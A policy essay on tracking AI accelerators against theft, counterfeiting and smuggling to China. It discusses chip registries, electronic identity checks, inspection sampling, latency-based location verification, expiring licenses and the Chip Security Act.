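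If an unregistered GPU has a valid certificate, someone may have failed to report it, or the factory may have made and certified more chips than it declared. A duplicate identity usually means somebody copied a number wrongly. But if two GPUs at different sites both pass the electronic check under the same identity, someone has probably extracted a key, and Nvidia would need to investigate at once.

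### A shipment of 10,000

Suppose a server maker ships 10,000 accelerators worth $300 million to a data center. In transit, thieves steal 20 and swap another five for worn accelerators of the same model, relabeled with the serial numbers of the five originals. The data center receives 9,980 units.

Paper checks don't reveal the 20 missing units or the five swapped ones, because the invoice, the packing list and the certificates of conformance all show 10,000 units. If staff also scan the labels on arrival, they can identify the 20 missing units, but the five swapped ones still pass because their labels are correct.

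*Sampling* isn't much help against so few swaps. Suppose the staff run the electronic check on 119 units, the largest sample CALCE lists for visual inspection, chosen at random from the serial numbers on the shipping list. They have about a 21 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing accelerators and a 6 percent chance of picking a swapped one. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the five swaps, they would need to check about 4,500 units.

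*An electronic check of every unit* finds all 25 problems only if staff compare the results with the shipping list. The five replacements are genuine Nvidia products, so a program that tests only for authenticity will pass all 9,980. The comparison shows that 25 identities on the list are missing and that five of those found are not on the list. The registry can then show who last held those five, which gives investigators a starting point.

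The full check will also produce false alarms. If 0.5 percent of good units fail at first because of a loose connection or the wrong driver, staff will have to sort out about 50 false alarms along with the five swaps. At 15 minutes each, that is about 14 hours of work.

If the server maker ran the same check when it packed the shipment, the theft must have happened between its loading dock and the data center. None of this shows where the stolen accelerators are now.

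The example covers theft and swapping. The table shows how well the same checks, along with laboratory inspection and factory counts, would work against other threats.

| Check | Remarked | Cloned | Overproduced | Swapped | Diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and labels | Crude fakes only | Crude fakes only | No | Only if labels differ | Only if records conflict |
| Laboratory inspection | Usually | If the die differs | No | If the replacement looks different | No |
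| Factory count | No | No | Yes, with reliable records | No | No |
| Electronic check alone | Yes | Yes, unless someone has extracted a key | Only if the chip has no certificate | Only if the replacement is a fake | No |
| Electronic check of every unit, compared with the registry | Yes | Yes, unless someone has extracted a key | Yes, if someone checks the chip | Yes | Shows that a chip is missing, but not where it is |

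To keep overproduced chips from getting certificates, the designer should certify only chips that it has already entered in the registry.

### Who would run it

Researchers have proposed chip registries for several years. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* included a record of AI chip owners in a plan for verifying limits on AI training, so that nobody could stockpile chips without inspectors knowing. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* would have the Bureau of Industry and Security require registration at manufacture and track later transfers. It would also increase the bureau's funding and possibly extend US rules on foreign-made products, so that officials could track ownership abroad. *OHGOOD* would assign the register to a separate body and start with a broad list of chips, because officials can easily remove a type later but would struggle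 to trace chips they had left out.

Congress has considered a less centralized approach. A July 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow American companies to verifiably certify continuous, secure control of their chips instead of undergoing location checks. A company would need a good inventory to support such a certificate, but the government wouldn't necessarily have an inventory of its own.

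Nvidia has the keys and knows its direct customers, so it could probably start a registry sooner than anyone else. But it also has a commercial reason not to check too closely where those customers send their GPUs. It would be better for Nvidia to certify chip identities while a government agency or treaty body keeps the ownership records. The Bureau of Industry and Security could make registration a condition of export licenses. Other countries might not want an American agency to hold a list of their computing power, though, and an international body or a shared ledger would be easier for them to accept.

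The Defense Department's registry for items worth $5,000 or more relies on the holder's word. An electronic check would give the chip registry better evidence.

Cloud companies will worry about confidentiality, because a complete registry would show competitors how much computing power they have and when they are expanding. The registry's operator could let buyers check only one thing, such as whether the seller is the registered owner of a particular accelerator. Regulators could see totals by company and open individual records only for an investigation. The registry needs only a GPU's identity, the date and the result of the check. This is far less than Fleet Intelligence collects, which includes the GPU's temperature and workload.

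Foundries and packagers would want similar protection for their production data. At SEMI's October 2025 summit, Randy Hall of the Provenance Chain Network described ways to share records with authorized users without exposing sensitive manufacturing details (SEMI, 2025). Participants also found that gaps in the standards still limit wider use.

*Cost* shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Suppose companies spend $5 per accelerator to record each of the eight events, and the registry costs $50 million a year to run and adds 5 million new accelerators a year. The total is $50 per accelerator, or about 0.2 percent of a $30,000 price. For the shipment of 10,000, the installation check would cost about $50,000 and expose the loss of $750,000 worth of hardware. These costs are guesses, but even if they were ten times higher, the registry would add less than 2 percent to the price.

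### Repair and salvage

Accelerators wear out, and the repair trade is already substantial. Notebookcheck reports that a Chinese specialist set up a subsidiary in late 2024 that now refurbishes as many as 500 AI GPUs a month. The United States has blocked sales of the H100 and A100 to China since 2022, and many of the chips already there have run at full load for years. The parts that need repair include power circuits, memory and fans.

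Replacing a fan doesn't affect the registry, but moving a GPU package to another board does, because the electronic identity moves with the package while the printed serial number stays on the old board. Anyone who relied on the label would identify the wrong GPU. After the repair, the workshop should run the electronic check and update the links between package, board and server. It should also report the empty board, because a counterfeiter could use it to make a fake look convincing.

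Nvidia has added a way to repair memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs in place, partly to avoid unnecessary returns. Each return avoided means several fewer transfers to record in the registry and several fewer chances for a mistake or theft.

Dead GPUs are the hardest to account for because they can't complete the electronic check. An owner could report a working accelerator as dead, hand over another broken GPU in its place and sell the good one. If a million accelerators are in service and 5 percent fail each year, the registry must close 50,000 entries annually. If only 2 percent of those reports are false, 1,000 working accelerators a year will disappear from the records.

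The registry could require owners to return dead GPUs to the manufacturer, which could try to revive them or match their dies to its production records. That would cost more than a scrap certificate, but the manufacturer could limit these checks to a random sample and to GPUs from owners with unusually high failure rates.

Nvidia could also revoke the certificate of every GPU that an owner reports as dead. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of any device identity certificate, so a later buyer who checked would learn that the GPU was supposed to be scrap. For a missing GPU, Nvidia could use its system's existing "hold" status, which is temporary and triggers a warning. Revocation wouldn't necessarily stop the GPU from working, so it would deter only buyers who run the check.

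## When the holder of the chip wants to deceive the checker

A defense contractor can lose a lot of money by installing a fake chip, so it sends doubtful parts to a laboratory and wants an accurate answer. A company that has smuggled an AI accelerator into China wants to hide the chip's location, because it may lose the chip if an official learns where it is. The chip is genuine and would pass an authenticity test. The company also decides who enters the building where the chip is kept and whether the chip ever goes online.

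A contractor can refuse to buy a chip that nobody has tested, which gives the seller a reason to cooperate. Export officials don't have that leverage over an AI chip that its holder has already paid for. If the chip doesn't respond to an electronic check, it may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or on a secure network with no outside connection.

### Which defense measures need a willing holder

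| Measure | What the chip's holder has to do |
|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | Choose permitted sellers and keep the records |
| Laboratory inspection | Hand over chips, including some for destruction |
| GIDEP reports | Report its own suspect parts |
| DNA marking | Let someone swab the mark |
| SHIELD dielet | Let someone hold a probe against the package |
| Electronic identity check | Switch the chip on and let it answer |
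| Registry | Report installation, resale and destruction |
| Production count | Nothing |
| Factory accreditation | Nothing |

Inspectors can count production and vet factories without the holder's help because they do that work before the chip reaches a customer. With a good count, officials may know that a million accelerators exist and that they have located 950,000, but they won't know where to look for the other 50,000.

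A holder can defeat most of the other measures by keeping people away from the chip, and can falsify the registry by reporting chips as scrapped when they are not.

### How many accelerators have gone missing

Nobody can count smuggled AI chips directly, so the estimates are rough. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they had to rely largely on press reports and other public evidence of smuggling.

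The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year at the same pace. This may be close to 140,000 only by coincidence, because smugglers charge a markup and part of the money pays for the rest of the server.

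Nvidia has changed its public position on whether its chips are being smuggled to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to *To Track or Not to Track* (The Wire China, 2025). At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

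Criminal cases provide firmer evidence about particular shipments, but only for schemes that investigators discovered. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The buyer was a company whose name suggested a real estate business. In December, prosecutors in Texas announced that Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. The US government now allows some H200 sales to China case by case, so part of that trade might be legal today with a license.

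The Super Micro case of March 2026 is much larger. If a server with eight GPUs costs $350,000, the $2.5 billion cited in the charges would buy about 7,100 servers with a total of 57,000 GPUs. If the charges are true, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks much too low, although their estimate covers only 2024.

Two of these cases involve deception that defense inspectors would recognize. In charges related to the Texas case, prosecutors allege that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company. The aim was to disguise expensive chips as ordinary ones, whereas counterfeiters usually relabel cheap chips to raise their price. In the Super Micro case, an American inspector allegedly saw fake equipment in place of the real servers.

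An electronic check could have exposed both tricks. But customs officers can't unpack and switch on every computer that leaves the country, and inspectors have to insist on running the check themselves.

### Inspections that the holder can't prepare for

An inspector learns little by asking a data center to show a few of its AI chips, because the staff will choose ones that are there. The inspector should instead pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see those specific ones.

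Suppose a site should hold 10,000 accelerators but has secretly sold 500. If an inspector picks 60 of the 10,000 at random to check, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. If the site has sold only 50, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would need to check about 580 chips to get back to 95 percent. Software can check many GPUs at once, so checking them all may be easier.

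The timing of an audit matters as much as the choice of chips to check, because a company with advance notice can borrow accelerators from another site or bring back some that it has moved. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this criticism of the bill now before Congress, which refers to "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors already use unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones.

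Comparing the GPUs' electronic identities between sites also helps, because it reveals when a company has shown the same GPUs twice. If a company shows the same 1,000 GPUs at two data centers in different weeks, an inspector who only counts them will credit it with 2,000.

Inspectors won't reach every site often. If they visit a tenth of all sites each year, chosen at random, a site that has sold its chips has a 27 percent chance of a visit within three years. Visiting suspicious sites more often would improve the odds of catching violators. The penalty also has to be large enough to discourage a company that expects not to be caught, and losing access to future chips may deter a cloud company more than a fine would. Outside the United States, inspectors also need the host government's permission.

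### Permission that runs out

Officials could avoid much of the searching if a GPU stopped working without regular approval. Its firmware would require a new license every 90 days, say, and renewal could work as follows:

1. The GPU generates a random number and signs it with its secret key.
2. The licensing authority identifies the GPU and decides whether it has enough evidence of where the GPU is and who holds it.
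3. The authority signs a license that contains the random number and works only on that GPU.
4. The GPU checks the authority's signature and runs for another 90 days.

The GPU would have to measure the 90 days between renewals by its own operating time, because the holder could change an ordinary clock. If a GPU has a useful life of five years, a smuggler who took it just after a renewal would get less than 5 percent of that life. The holder would have to come to the authority to renew, instead of the authority having to find the holder, as it usually does.

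Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, has supported this idea since at least 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an early plan to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

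A fault at the licensing authority could shut down data centers whose operators have done nothing wrong, and an attacker who gained control of the system could do so deliberately. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Foreign buyers might also turn to Chinese accelerators to avoid needing U.S. government approval every few months. The system also would not give the authority control over GPUs already in China, because their holders have no reason to install firmware that could turn them off.

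### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A location check is less drastic. A server at a known site, or landmark, sends the GPU a fresh random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If the reply arrives over fiber after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers out and back, so the GPU is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. A cautious checker would use 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links can be faster than fiber. That would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

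A holder can delay the reply to make a GPU seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A computer beside the landmark can't answer for the GPU unless someone has extracted the GPU's key. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the traffic may have taken a roundabout route or the GPU may have been slow to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance, so the checker should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

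How useful this method is depends on geography. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip between them through fiber would take about 20 milliseconds even on a straight route. A GPU that answers a Singapore landmark in 3 milliseconds therefore isn't in China. Hanoi, however, is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A GPU would have to answer a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China by this method alone, and ordinary network and signing delays could easily exceed that. Landmarks in several directions can narrow the area where the GPU could be.

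CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance through fiber and back in only 0.32 milliseconds, so this accuracy would require nearby landmarks and very consistent timing. Even then, the check couldn't distinguish between two data centers in the same city.

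The check also covers only the moment when a GPU responds. A GPU that responds from Malaysia every day hasn't spent a month in Shenzhen, but one that responds once a year could easily have done so. A GPU that stays offline never responds, so officials need a rule for how long a GPU may go without responding before its owner must explain why.

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies have rented accelerators in foreign data centers, and those chips would pass the check. A remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in November 2026 addresses this separately. It requires an overseas data center to get a license before supplying more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. That is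 roughly the combined rating of 760 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply. Officials need customer records as well as chip locations to enforce the rule.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. The original bill would have required chipmakers to add technology that verifies a chip's location before export. Later versions allow other methods too. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version to the House defense bill on June 28 that permits:

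- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another company that the Commerce Department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

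The second option keeps the July 2025 draft's requirement that an American company certify its control of the chips. The department could vary the method by region and company. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but require location checks from an unfamiliar company in a country with a smuggling problem.

The table gives the deadlines in the June text and the dates they would fall on if the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026.

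| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must or may do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose | July 29, 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 27, 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue a final rule and require a method for exported chips | December 31, 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess possible improvements | From December 31, 2028 |
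| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require the improvements, if it chooses | End of 2030, after the first assessment |

Rehman objects that these deadlines are too slow. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require a method, half the present limit, and called for the assessment of improvements after one year. It also obliged the department to adopt suitable improvements, which the June text leaves optional. The department could act before the deadlines, but the text doesn't oblige it to.

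Another change could matter more. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a method fails to confirm a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may include" such a duty. Without that duty, a company could lose contact with 1,000 GPUs and not have to tell anyone under this law.

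The June text also doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. It covers only products for data centers, and puts no duties on a foundry that didn't design the chip. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and met a further condition about foreign competition. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

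The bill's requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States. That leaves a gap for schemes like the one in the Texas case, where the alleged relabeling took place in American warehouses. Location software might still reveal a relabeled GPU later, but only if the chipmaker had installed the software on domestic models too and the GPU went online.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. This is the closest the bill comes to a registry like the one outlined earlier. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a future treaty. That is a good reason to start the record before anyone needs it, since it would be hard to reconstruct the history of chips sold in 2027 if records began in 2030.

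Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it and two other chip bills when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last needed approval on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement."

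The final text was due within days, but it does not appear to have been public by December 5. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only House versions, so the deadlines and the reporting duty could still change. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill.

### Can the industry do it?

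The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In an interview published on November 12, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster recalled the company answering technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

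Foster supports the bill, says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and got no public confirmation from the company. But other evidence supports his account. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as describing software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already work on H100s. Independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was available.

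On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to verify the location and identity of their products with its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are at authorized sites. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 GPUs already use the service and that Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement begins.

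The trade associations' objection about scale is stronger. They want location checks validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody can gather such evidence without deploying the checks. Still, errors could become a burden. If officials checked a million exported accelerators every day and 0.1 percent failed for innocent reasons, they would have 1,000 false alarms a day. The June text allows time to verify or repair a faulty mechanism before any report to BIS, which should remove many of these. Starting in a few high-risk countries would also give officials evidence about errors before they expanded the system.

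A smuggler who already has the GPUs can leave the software off, so Nvidia's new requirement will work best on companies that want to buy more.

### What cooperative companies can contribute

Many companies do want to buy more. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were a hurdle for honest customers. But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get sales approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it."

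Nvidia can use its control of scarce chips to pressure other companies. It now reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating GPUs, and can take the chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

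Some owners have their own reasons to track their chips. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the location of its in-house AI chips to protect them from theft, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* in Tom's Hardware. An insurer or lender with $300 million at stake in a data center should also want evidence that the GPUs exist and are still there, and could require regular electronic checks as a condition of the policy or loan.

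This cooperation makes it easier to detect diverted chips. Suppose a country has imported a million accelerators and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, or 2 percent. If an inspector tries to locate ten at random, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one will be missing. Now suppose honest companies prove that they still hold 900,000. All the diverted chips must be among the other 100,000, where they make up 20 percent. If the inspector picks ten from that group instead, the chance that at least one will be missing rises to 89 percent.

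That calculation assumes the honest companies' evidence is good. A company that passes every check can still rent its GPUs to a forbidden customer or sell them a week later. An honest distributor can also supply a front company, much as TSMC made dies for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei. Regular checks would limit how long a sale could stay hidden, but officials would still have to investigate who owns the companies that buy and rent the chips.
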